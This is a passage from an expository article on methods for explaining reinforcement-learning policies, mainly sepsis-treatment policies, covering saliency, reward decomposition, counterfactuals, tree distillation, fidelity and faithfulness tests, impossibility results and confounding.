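where the sum runs over all available actions b. It then measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when the program removes a feature. Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so the shares hardly change and the queen gets a low score. SARFA also looks at how the remaining actions compare with one another. It works out their shares without the chosen action, before and after the change, and measures how far the two sets differ using D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The saliency S combines the two parts:

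K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A feature should therefore score highly if removing it lowers the chosen action's share without changing the balance among the other actions. In an invented sepsis case, the shares are 0.60 for a vasopressor, 0.30 for fluids and 0.10 for neither. Setting lactate to a normal value changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The vasopressor loses 0.20, but fluids still have three times the share of neither, so D, which measures the change in balance, is 0 and lactate scores 0.33. If setting temperature to normal instead changed the shares to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, D would be 0.55 and temperature would score 0.31. That score is only slightly lower, even though the two alternatives have swapped shares.

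SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the reward. The AI Clinician's Q-values can range from −100 to 100. If its developers had divided every reward by 100, no recommendation would have changed, but a gap of 8 between two actions' Q-values would have become 0.08. The better action's share would fall from 99.97% to 52%, and the saliency of every feature would change.

Skilled chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's saliency maps and 57% with no maps. But chess suits the method unusually well, because a program can remove a piece from the board. A patient always has some lactate level, so the developer has to choose a replacement value, and the scores also depend on that choice.

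### Why this and not that?

A doctor who was about to give fluids may want to know why the policy prefers a vasopressor. The developers could show her the gap between the two Q-values, but she would learn only that one is bigger. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that a Q-value condenses all the future rewards into a single number, and that the experiences behind it are no longer accessible after training.

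Reward decomposition keeps the reasons separate. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types c and learn a Q-value for each, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Take an invented sepsis policy whose designers reward survival and penalise kidney damage and fluid overload. For one patient its Q-values are:

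| | Survival | Kidney | Fluid overload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 0.62 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| Fluids | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| Difference | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.08 |

The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. Three terms are easy to read, but a policy with a dozen reward types would produce a long row. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the terms that decide the matter. Writing Δ_c for the difference in each column, the calculation is:

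1. Add up the size of every term that counts against the chosen action. This is the disadvantage, d, which here is 0.06.
2. Find the smallest set of favourable terms whose sum is greater than d. Fluid overload is enough by itself, because 0.12 > 0.06.
3. Add up that set without its smallest member. This is v, the most that one could keep after dropping a reason. Here only one term is in the set, so v = 0.
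4. Find the smallest set of unfavourable terms whose total size is greater than v. Here it is the kidney term, which shows why the overload term was needed.

The policy recommends a vasopressor because the lower risk of fluid overload outweighs the greater risk to the kidneys. This explanation omits survival, which favours the vasopressor by only 0.02, not enough to make up for the kidney term. The recommendation therefore depends on how heavily the designers chose to penalise overload. If that penalty had been less than a third as large, with everything else the same, fluids would have scored higher.

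A doctor can check this explanation against the patient by listening to the lungs for signs of excess fluid. If the patient is clearly short of fluid, she has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. The nurse in London who worried that extra fluid would overload her patient could have seen whether the policy had given that risk any weight. The AI Clinician's reward had no term for that risk. Survival was its only reward, so there is nothing to decompose. The second network that Raghu and colleagues built would suit the method better, because its Q-values combine survival with changes in organ failure and lactate.

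Developers have to learn the separate Q-values carefully. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, each component learns from the target

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that type and a⁺ is the next action with the highest total Q-value. All the components thus assume the same future actions. An earlier method let each component assume whichever next action was best for its own reward type. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The gold component assumed that the agent would go back for the gold, the treasure component assumed that it would take the treasure, and the sum counted both. A sepsis policy trained like this might assume one course of treatment to protect the kidneys and another to save the patient's life, although the patient can have only one.

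The components can also reveal mistakes in the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft and found that bonuses for low speed and closeness to the landing pad determined nearly all its decisions, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The bonuses were only meant to help training. A hospital's developers could use the same method to check whether a policy was choosing treatments more to improve the lactate value than to help the patient recover.

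Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct components when the Q-values are stored in a table, but the proof does not cover deep networks. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The main weakness is that the designers must split the reward into types that mean something to the user. If the developers of a finished network never did this, somebody would have to fit the components afterwards, and their sum might not match the network's own Q-values.

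Alabdulkarim and colleagues train extra models called influence predictors, one for each source of reward, alongside the policy. To answer a "why not" question, their program simulates the results of the policy's action and of the user's alternative, then compares the strength of each influence in the two simulations. In their example, a robot avoids a shorter route and the explanation reads "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". This is easy to act on, since the owner could block the stairs. However, each predictor learns to estimate the largest reward or penalty of its type that an agent could reach if it tried. The stairs predictor therefore measures how easily a robot could fall if it tried to, not how likely this robot is to fall. The method also needs a simulator, which in sepsis would be another model built from old records.

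A causal model can explain the steps between an action and its reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) start with a hand-drawn diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others, and through which actions. As the policy trains, a program uses the policy's experience to fit an equation to each arrow. In the diagram for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, arrows lead from building supply depots to the size of the army, and from there to the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

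To explain why the policy took an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links. For a "why not" question, it also follows the arrows from the alternative and reports where the two differ. For example, a user asks why the policy built a supply depot and not a barracks. There is one depot, and the equations give three as the best number at that point. A template turns this into the explanation that having more supply depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

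This explanation describes how the game works more than how the network does. The network may never have represented the number of depots as a step towards a bigger army, and the explanation would be the same if it had chosen the depot for some other reason. Madumal and colleagues argue that drawing the arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the arrows can be tested against data. That is reasonable for a game with nine variables. But in sepsis, doctors disagree about how fluid affects circulation in a patient in shock, and in equations fitted to hospital records, the effects of severe illness could appear to be effects of treatment.

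### What would change the advice?

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the case in which the policy would recommend something else. A program starts from the patient's readings x and searches for the closest readings x′ that change the recommendation:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x)

where π(x) is the policy's recommendation and d is a measure of distance. The result might be "if lactate had been 2.9 instead of 4.1, the policy would have recommended fluids". A doctor can use this to judge how close the decision was. If lowering lactate from 4.1 to 4.0 is enough to change the recommendation, a repeat blood test could easily reverse it.

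Altering single readings does not work for policies that take images as input, because changing a few pixels rarely produces a meaningful picture. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mention two systems that instead create a whole altered state. One of them, by Huber and colleagues, uses adversarial learning, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

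The main weakness is that "closest" has no natural meaning. Someone has to decide whether ten points of blood pressure is a bigger change than one unit of lactate, and a different decision can produce a different explanation. The closest state may also be medically absurd, such as when lactate returns to normal while every other reading indicates severe shock. With a clustered policy such as the AI Clinician, the search would find the nearest border between two of the 750 groups, and the patient might cross it because of a change in some reading that no doctor would consider relevant. Researchers have done comparatively little work on this, according to a survey cited by Saulières.

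### What did it learn from?

Past cases can help a doctor judge whether a recommendation has any basis in experience. One approach estimates which training records shaped the network's output. Qian and colleagues point to influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted for neural networks in 2017, as a way to do this. They estimate how the error on the present case would change if one training record counted slightly more:

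influence of record i ≈ −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here g lists how the error on the present case responds to a small change in each of the network's weights, and gᵢ is the same list for record i. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change, and so how much the other records limit a shift in the weights. For the sepsis network, with roughly 24,000 weights, H has about 576 million entries, so developers of large networks have to approximate it.

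Influence methods rank past patients by how much their data affected the policy. For a Q-network the ranking is hard to interpret, because the network's training targets include its own estimates for the next step. Data from a patient who died on the third day affects the network's estimates for earlier steps, which then affect the targets for other patients. An influence calculation that treats the targets as fixed leaves out this indirect effect.

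The other approach finds similar patients without trying to trace the network's training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, measure the similarity of two patients' readings x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

The weights w show how much each reading counts, and ⊙ means that the program multiplies each reading by its own weight. The program learns the weights by predicting what doctors did, so two patients count as similar if doctors would tend to treat them alike. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and patients with a similarity of at least 0.95 count as neighbours.

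A hospital could use the neighbours to tell a doctor how many similar patients received each treatment and how they fared. A colleague would ask for similar information. But the patients who received more fluid may have been sicker in ways the readings did not capture, so the comparison may be unfair. The list also shows what happened to similar patients even if the policy made no use of them.

### What does it expect next?

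A Q-value contains a forecast of sorts, because it adds up the expected rewards at every future step:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and E stands for the expected value. The addition hides when each reward should arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, propose undoing this compression by explaining an action through its expected outcomes over time.

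In the toy example, fluids carry an overload penalty of 0.14. The Q-value is the same whether nearly all of that penalty falls in the next four hours or most of it comes on the third day. In the first case the doctor knows when to watch the patient's breathing, while in the second she may have time to give a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more fluid.

Forecasts of the patient's condition are often more useful than forecasts of reward. For each group of patients, Zhang and colleagues plot the expected blood pressure after each treatment and the probability of moving into each of the other groups. With only 19 groups, they can make these forecasts by counting the transitions between them, whereas a deep Q-network would need a second model to make them.

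The doctor can later compare a forecast with what happened, which is an advantage, although one patient's course is weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound. The forecast is also an average, so if half of similar patients recover quickly and half deteriorate, it will not match what happens to either group. Like the Q-value, it is based on the doctor continuing to follow the policy.

### How does it behave in general?

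A hospital deciding whether to try a policy needs an overview, and nobody has time to watch it make thousands of recommendations. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS (2018) selects the most important moments. A program runs the policy, records the states it passes through, and scores each one:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state is important if the best action is much better than the worst, so its score is the difference between their values. The user watches a summary made of short clips that show what the policy did around the highest-scoring states. If the vasopressor and fluids in the toy example were the only options, that state would score 0.08. If the two options were worth 0.70 and 0.20 for another patient, that patient's state would score 0.50 and appear in the summary first.

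The formula is less suitable when some of the options are terrible. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses, and a patient might have a high score because the largest doses of both drugs, which no doctor would consider giving, would be disastrous. The score also relies on the policy's own Q-values, which are least reliable for actions that doctors rarely took, so a summary chosen this way could be dominated by the cases with the worst estimates. A developer might welcome such a summary, but it could mislead a doctor. Clips also show what the policy does but not why. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore combines summaries with the separate Q-values from reward decomposition.

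A second way to describe the whole policy is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. The best-known method for policies is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to turn a deep network into a decision tree:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chooses.
2. Draw a new sample from these records, favouring states with a high value of V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy.
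3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Run the tree, look up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and add these examples to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Step 2 focuses the tree on states where a mistake would have serious consequences. When the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals max Q(s, a), so the formula in step 2 is the same one HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick its clips. Step 4 is necessary because a small mistake can lead the tree into states the network never visited, for which the tree has no training examples.

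Bastani and colleagues produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that matched their networks' perfect scores on a version of the video game *Pong*, a simpler variant of it, and cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. They could also prove properties of the trees. For the simpler game, they used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree would miss the ball. It found one, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A hospital could similarly check whether any branch of a tree recommends a large dose of fluid for a patient who is passing almost no urine. This would be much harder to check in a deep network.

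Later researchers found VIPER less impressive. According to *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), VIPER's perfect cart-pole score came from an easier, 200-step version of the task. On the 500-step version, another team measured an average of only 367, though the 2024 paper's own attempts reached 457 and 480. That paper also found no benefit from favouring the states where a wrong action loses the most reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) states that the tree performs badly whenever no tree can approximate the network well.

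In medicine, the main difficulty is step 4, because a hospital can't let an untrained tree treat patients to see where its mistakes lead, as a program can with *Pong*. Developers have to use recorded states or a simulator instead. VIPER also can't handle a continuous range of actions, so developers have to group doses into bands, as the AI Clinician's developers did.

A tree with 1,000 nodes is readable only in a limited sense. If it is evenly balanced, a doctor needs to answer about nine questions to reach a recommendation, which is manageable. But getting an overall picture of the policy means reading about 500 endings.

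### How closely the tree matches the network

Developers usually measure the success of distillation by fidelity, the share of states in which the imitation and the original choose the same action:

F = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states tested)

Qian and colleagues tested policies for several video games and found that how often an imitation chooses the same action as the original policy can be a poor guide to how well the imitation performs. In a simulated spacecraft landing, a decision tree chose the same action as one deep network in 78% of states, and a simpler formula, logistic regression, did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's total reward, while the formula earned 198.4%. A few different actions at critical moments can cause a landing to fail, and an imitation can also outperform a mediocre original.

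Their trees for *Ms. Pac-Man* show another limit. One matched the network's score almost exactly, but its first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is a number that another neural network extracted from the screen, and nobody has established what it stands for. A reader can therefore follow the tree without learning anything about the game. Trees for sepsis policies avoid this problem if their inputs are named readings.

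Lan, Yu and Charles (2025), in *From Black Box to Bedside*, report far higher fidelity for sepsis. They trained deep Q-networks on intensive care records and added behaviour cloning, which rewards a network for imitating doctors. Agreement with doctors rose from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering the policy's estimated value. They then distilled the policies into shallow decision trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

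At that rate, the tree and the network would differ at most twice in 1,000 recommendations. Over a patient's 18 decisions, the chance of at least one difference would be about 3.5%, if the differences were independent. This fidelity is impressive, but less so if the recommendations vary little. In the blood pressure records that Zhang and colleagues used, patients received no treatment in 83% of the time steps. If a policy recommended no treatment equally often, a tree that never recommended treatment would match it 83% of the time. Separate fidelity figures for each dose would show whether a tree also matched the policy's recommendations to treat.

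If a shallow tree makes the same recommendation as the network 998 times in 1,000, a hospital could use the tree instead of the network and remove the risk of a false explanation. The network agrees with doctors about 90% of the time, so any improvement on current care would have to come from the other 10% of decisions. Someone with the tree could look up those decisions and ask specialists about them.

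### A policy that needs no imitation

Saulières counts 54 works that build a readable policy from the start and 34 that use distillation, fitting a readable model to an opaque policy. Zhang and colleagues took the first approach in a study of hypotension, or low blood pressure, covering 15,653 intensive care stays. They reasoned that a policy is only needed where doctors disagree, so they used a program with the similarity measure described above to find moments when patients had a mean arterial pressure below 65 and similar patients had received different treatments. Grouping these moments reduced 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions.

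In each region the policy chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Everywhere else, doctors treat patients as they already do. Because there are so few regions, the team could work out the best choices with a simple algorithm and show the whole policy in a single figure. They did this for three rewards, one based on survival, one on the risk of death and one on blood pressure.

This policy has no fidelity figure because it does not imitate another model. The team instead used off-policy evaluation, which estimated that all three versions would perform better than current practice. The estimates were based on the equivalent of 705 to 785 patients, compared with 25 in the evaluation by Gottesman and colleagues. Many more records match this policy because it recommends only what doctors often did. Zhang and colleagues still warn that good estimates do not guarantee effective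 or even safe recommendations.

Reading the policy revealed things that the estimates could not. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. Most likely, these patients tended to die in the data whatever doctors did, so the algorithm learned that treatment was of little use. In another region, where blood pressure was only slightly low, the version rewarded for raising blood pressure recommended a vasopressor, as doctors did, and the other two recommended no treatment. A doctor can see that the versions disagree there because their goals differ. The team also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy, hoping to learn why, but the notes gave plans without reasons.

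This simplicity limits the policy, which gives no doses and whose regions are averages over patients who may differ in important ways. A doctor can read the row for region 17, but a program decides which patients belong there, using a clustering procedure that is harder to follow than the table. The team hopes that hospitals could eventually turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer at the bedside, but this would also require a plain description of each region.

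### Descriptions written by language models

Few doctors want to read attribution scores or tree branches, so developers increasingly use a language model to put them into prose. Qian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write an explanation of each of their decision trees and equations. Such a text is two steps removed from the policy, because it describes a tree that only approximates the network. If the tree matches the network in 78% of states and the text describes the tree correctly in 95%, the text will describe the network's choice correctly in only about 74%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

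Someone can detect errors of this kind by comparing the text with the tree, but additions are harder to notice. Suppose a branch recommends a vasopressor when lactate is above 4. A language model might write that the policy recommends a vasopressor "because high lactate suggests that the tissues are short of oxygen". The medicine is sound, but the reason came from the language model's general knowledge, since the tree contains only a threshold. A doctor would read this as the policy's reasoning and probably find it more convincing than the branch alone.

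In rationale generation, an older technique, developers collect people's explanations of what they would do in various situations and train a model to produce similar ones for the policy's actions. These rationales have no connection to the policy's workings, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they are faithful.

Fixed templates give safer but duller explanations than a language model does. The sentence about supply depots that Madumal and colleagues generated is clumsy, but every part of it comes from their causal model, so a developer who finds a mistake knows which part of the model to check. Developers could get some of the same protection with a language model by having it mark which branch or score each statement came from and deleting any statement without a source.

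## Whether an explanation is true to the policy

A fluent explanation can convince a doctor and still give the wrong reason for the dose a policy chose. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the policy's choice, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

One of the Vienna steroid policy's highest-ranked inputs was protein in the spinal fluid, which doctors seldom measure. If a similar policy recommends a steroid for a patient in septic shock, it may have responded to a sensible sign, such as the patient's need for vasopressors, or merely to the fact that another doctor had ordered a spinal tap.

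| Explanation | Real reason | Stated reason | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | Need for vasopressors | Need for vasopressors | The doctor checks the reason against the patient |
| Faithful but implausible | Spinal tap | Spinal tap | The doctor rejects the advice and reports a fault |
| Unfaithful and implausible | Need for vasopressors | Spinal tap | The doctor may reject sound advice |
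| Plausible but unfaithful | Spinal tap | Need for vasopressors | The doctor follows the advice and nobody finds the fault |

The last case is the dangerous one because the doctor looks at the chart, sees that the patient is on vasopressors, and feels reassured. She would see the same screen in the first case, so she can't tell which case she is in by judging the explanation, and someone has to test the policy itself to find out.

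### Changing the input

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the feature that supposedly mattered and run the policy again. If an explanation gives lactate as the main reason for recommending a vasopressor, a developer can replace the patient's lactate with a normal value. A fall in the probability of recommending the drug from 0.80 to 0.30 would support the explanation, while a fall to 0.78 would count against it.

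Changing one input at a time can still miss what a recommendation depends on. A policy might recommend a vasopressor whenever lactate is above 4 or creatinine is above 2. If a patient meets both conditions, lowering only one value below its threshold leaves the recommendation unchanged, even though it depends on the pair. The developer would have to lower both together to detect this dependence.

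Researchers who used saliency maps to explain game-playing policies rarely ran such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used these maps to make a total of 46 claims about policies. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would have been almost impossible to test, such as the claim that a policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

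Atrey and her co-authors then tested three hypotheses of this kind, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and alter the score. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Policies often open a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at it. The saliency maps seemed to support this explanation because they highlighted the tunnel. The team shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways, expecting the highlighting to move with them, but the highlighting grew fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

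This counts against the claim that the policy recognises tunnels wherever they are, but the policy may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the screen. The team also checked whether the map changed, not where the paddle went, so the experiment is better evidence of how to read the map than of how the policy plays.

The second game, *Amidar*, resembles *Pac-Man*. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. When the team froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the policy earned less reward, usually because its character died earlier. The score therefore affected the policy's play, but the map looked much the same throughout. Correlations between the change in the map and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly highlighted something the policy used, but did not show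 how the policy used it.

The third hypothesis was that enemies lit up when they came close, which would suggest that the policy had learned to avoid them. The researchers had that impression from watching, but over 1,000 frames they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They studied only two games and one training algorithm, but their mistaken impression shows how easily an observer can see a pattern that isn't there.

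Hospitals can't copy these experiments exactly, because changing one reading in a patient's record can produce a combination that no real patient could have. Games avoid this problem because the program redraws a valid screen when a researcher moves a wall. Taking the new value from a real patient whose other readings are similar would help, if the records contain such a patient.

### Randomising the network

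A developer can also check whether an explanation depends on the policy at all by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot have been describing the learned policy.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers, randomising the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM kept producing almost the same maps even when no trained weights were left. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

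Integrated gradients, the method Guan and Liu used on portfolio policies, gave a mixed result. After the team had randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but it had changed which pixels it marked as counting for the classification and which against. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

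The same thing could happen with a sepsis policy. Some methods multiply each reading by the network's sensitivity to it, so an extreme reading tends to score highly whatever the weights are. For a patient in shock, even a network with random weights might produce a list headed by low blood pressure and high lactate, which a doctor would find reasonable. Developers could check for this in minutes.

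Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program that used the network's weights to shuffle the 48 readings would give a different list after every randomisation and pass easily. Results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built so that only one of several objects determined the label, and on these Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The paper also points out that researchers generally have no known correct map to compare a saliency map with.

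### Testing a tree on unusual patients

If the test patients resemble the ones a decision tree learned from, the tree can imitate a network with high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons for the network's decisions.

A network might recommend a vasopressor when creatinine is high, while the tree meant to explain it recommends one when lactate is high. If the two readings are both high or both normal in 95% of patients, the tree's fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong about the network for every patient in the other 5%. A developer who tested only those patients would discover the mistake immediately, but testing thousands more whose readings match would never reveal it.

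Developers should therefore look for patients whose readings don't show the usual correlations, and for patients from other hospitals, where those correlations may differ. Lan and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.998 for their sepsis trees, so the trees closely match the policy for patients like those in the test. That fidelity may not hold at a hospital that treats many people with chronic kidney disease, whose creatinine is high for reasons unrelated to sepsis.

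### The limits of feature scores

Some problems with feature attribution are mathematical and would remain however carefully developers ran the method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and the model's average output. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

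A policy with lactate as its only input shows what can go wrong. Completeness means that the score for lactate must equal the policy's output for this patient minus its average output. In this invented case, two policies both give a 0.60 probability of recommending a vasopressor at the patient's lactate of 4.0, and both average 0.40 over all patients:

| | At 4.0 | At 4.5 | Average | Score for lactate |
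|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

A rise in lactate makes policy A more likely to recommend vasopressor and policy B less likely. Lactate still has the same score, +0.20, for both policies because the score depends on how each policy treats patients very different from this one. A doctor who read +0.20 as "higher lactate means more vasopressor" would be wrong about policy B.

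Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of inputs. Choose any behaviour near the patient and any score, and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains one that has both. Someone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the first is present. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, so it already reaches the limit.

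A worst case might never occur in practice, so the team also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time, and compared the change in the output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

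SHAP's arithmetic is correct in all these cases, but people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In finance, De la Rica Escudero and colleagues used SHAP to chart how far Apple's closing price had pushed a policy's holding in Apple up or down. An investor can't conclude from such a chart that a slightly higher price would have increased the holding.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For a sepsis network with 48 readings, trying 20 values of each takes 960 runs. Trying every combination of those values for every pair of readings takes about 450,000 runs, which is still manageable for a network that small. The doctor would get a direct answer to a question such as "would the advice change if the lactate were lower?", though some of the altered readings may describe a patient who could not exist.

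Later work has both extended and softened these results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider the set of functions a model could still be once its output for one case is known. They call an explanation informative if it makes this set less complex, as measured by how well the functions in it can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. For example, a gradient shows how steeply the output rises at a lactate of 4.0, but this does not help predict the output at 4.1 if the function can bend sharply in between.

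The explanations become informative if the developer can guarantee that the function is simple, for example that the tree is shallow or the output can't change abruptly. It would also help to certify that an explanation holds for a whole range of similar patients. Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless without such assurances and doubt that they could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Their criticism is fair for an auditor who wants to understand a model, but too harsh for a doctor with one patient. She can use a tested statement that a lactate of 2.9 would have changed the advice, even if she learns nothing about other patients from it.

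Developers often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over many cases and drop the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which this goes badly wrong, because a feature scores zero for every case in the data although the output clearly depends on it. The paper also shows that a small average does justify dropping the feature if developers shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. Shuffling creates many patients with impossible combinations of values, but they help here because they reveal behaviour that the original data can hide.

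Correlated features can also make explanations unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that in 68% of 77 public datasets, feature rankings were unstable when they retrained the model. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. Retraining it from a different random starting point can change which ranks first, and so which reason a refused applicant receives. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model, so the instability is a reason to question the training as much as the explanation. Averaging the rankings of 25 or more models makes them more stable, but the result describes the group rather than the one model that refused the applicant. The preprint calls for some caution because it wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

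Many of these failures come from choices that researchers leave unstated, such as which patients to compare with or what value to use for a missing reading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. The checklist would at least let a hospital see that two rankings differ because the patient was compared with a different group in each.

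### True to the policy, wrong about the patient

An explanation can pass every test above and still mislead a doctor about treatment. The tests check whether the explanation matches the policy, but the policy may have learned something false from the records it was trained on.

The usual cause is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 past patients have the same recorded state. Doctors at the bedside could see that 200 of them looked very ill, but nobody recorded it.

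| | Given a vasopressor | Deaths | Not given one | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked very ill | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Looked less ill | 160 | 16 (10%) | 640 | 96 (15%) |
| All patients | 320 | 96 (30%) | 680 | 120 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But doctors gave it to 80% of the patients who looked very ill and only 20% of the others, so it appears to raise the death rate in the bottom row, which is the only data the algorithm has. With a reward of plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, giving the drug has a Q-value of 40 and withholding it about 65, so the policy withholds it. If the table reflects the drug's true effect in each group, treating all 1,000 patients would lead to 180 deaths and treating none would lead to 240.

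A perfectly faithful explanation would be that the policy withholds the drug because more patients in this state survived without it. Changing the inputs or comparing the policy with a decision tree would confirm this. Zhao warns that developers can mistake confounding for the effect of treatment, and that cautious algorithms such as conservative Q-learning cannot fix the problem. The example has plenty of data on both choices, so an algorithm that avoids rare actions would still withhold the drug.

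Faithfulness is still worth having here. An experienced doctor who reads that patients did better without the drug may suspect that those patients were healthier to begin with. Researchers were similarly suspicious when a readable model treated asthma as protection against death from pneumonia. The doctor would have much less reason to be suspicious if a language model had rewritten the explanation as "the policy withholds the drug because blood pressure is likely to recover without it".

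### Invented content

Readers may not notice when an explanation contains false statements. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model explain the behaviour of simulated rescue workers, a medic and an engineer who moved through 20 rooms looking for victims and clearing rubble. In one version, the researchers distilled the agent's policy into a decision tree and gave the language model the branch behind each move. In another, they gave it only examples of the agent's actions in various situations.

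Forty people compared pairs of explanations and said which was more helpful for understanding the agent, giving 1,106 answers. They preferred explanations based on the tree to those based on examples. About half of the example-based explanations contained invented facts or reasoning, but people's preferences for these did not differ significantly from their preferences for the accurate ones.

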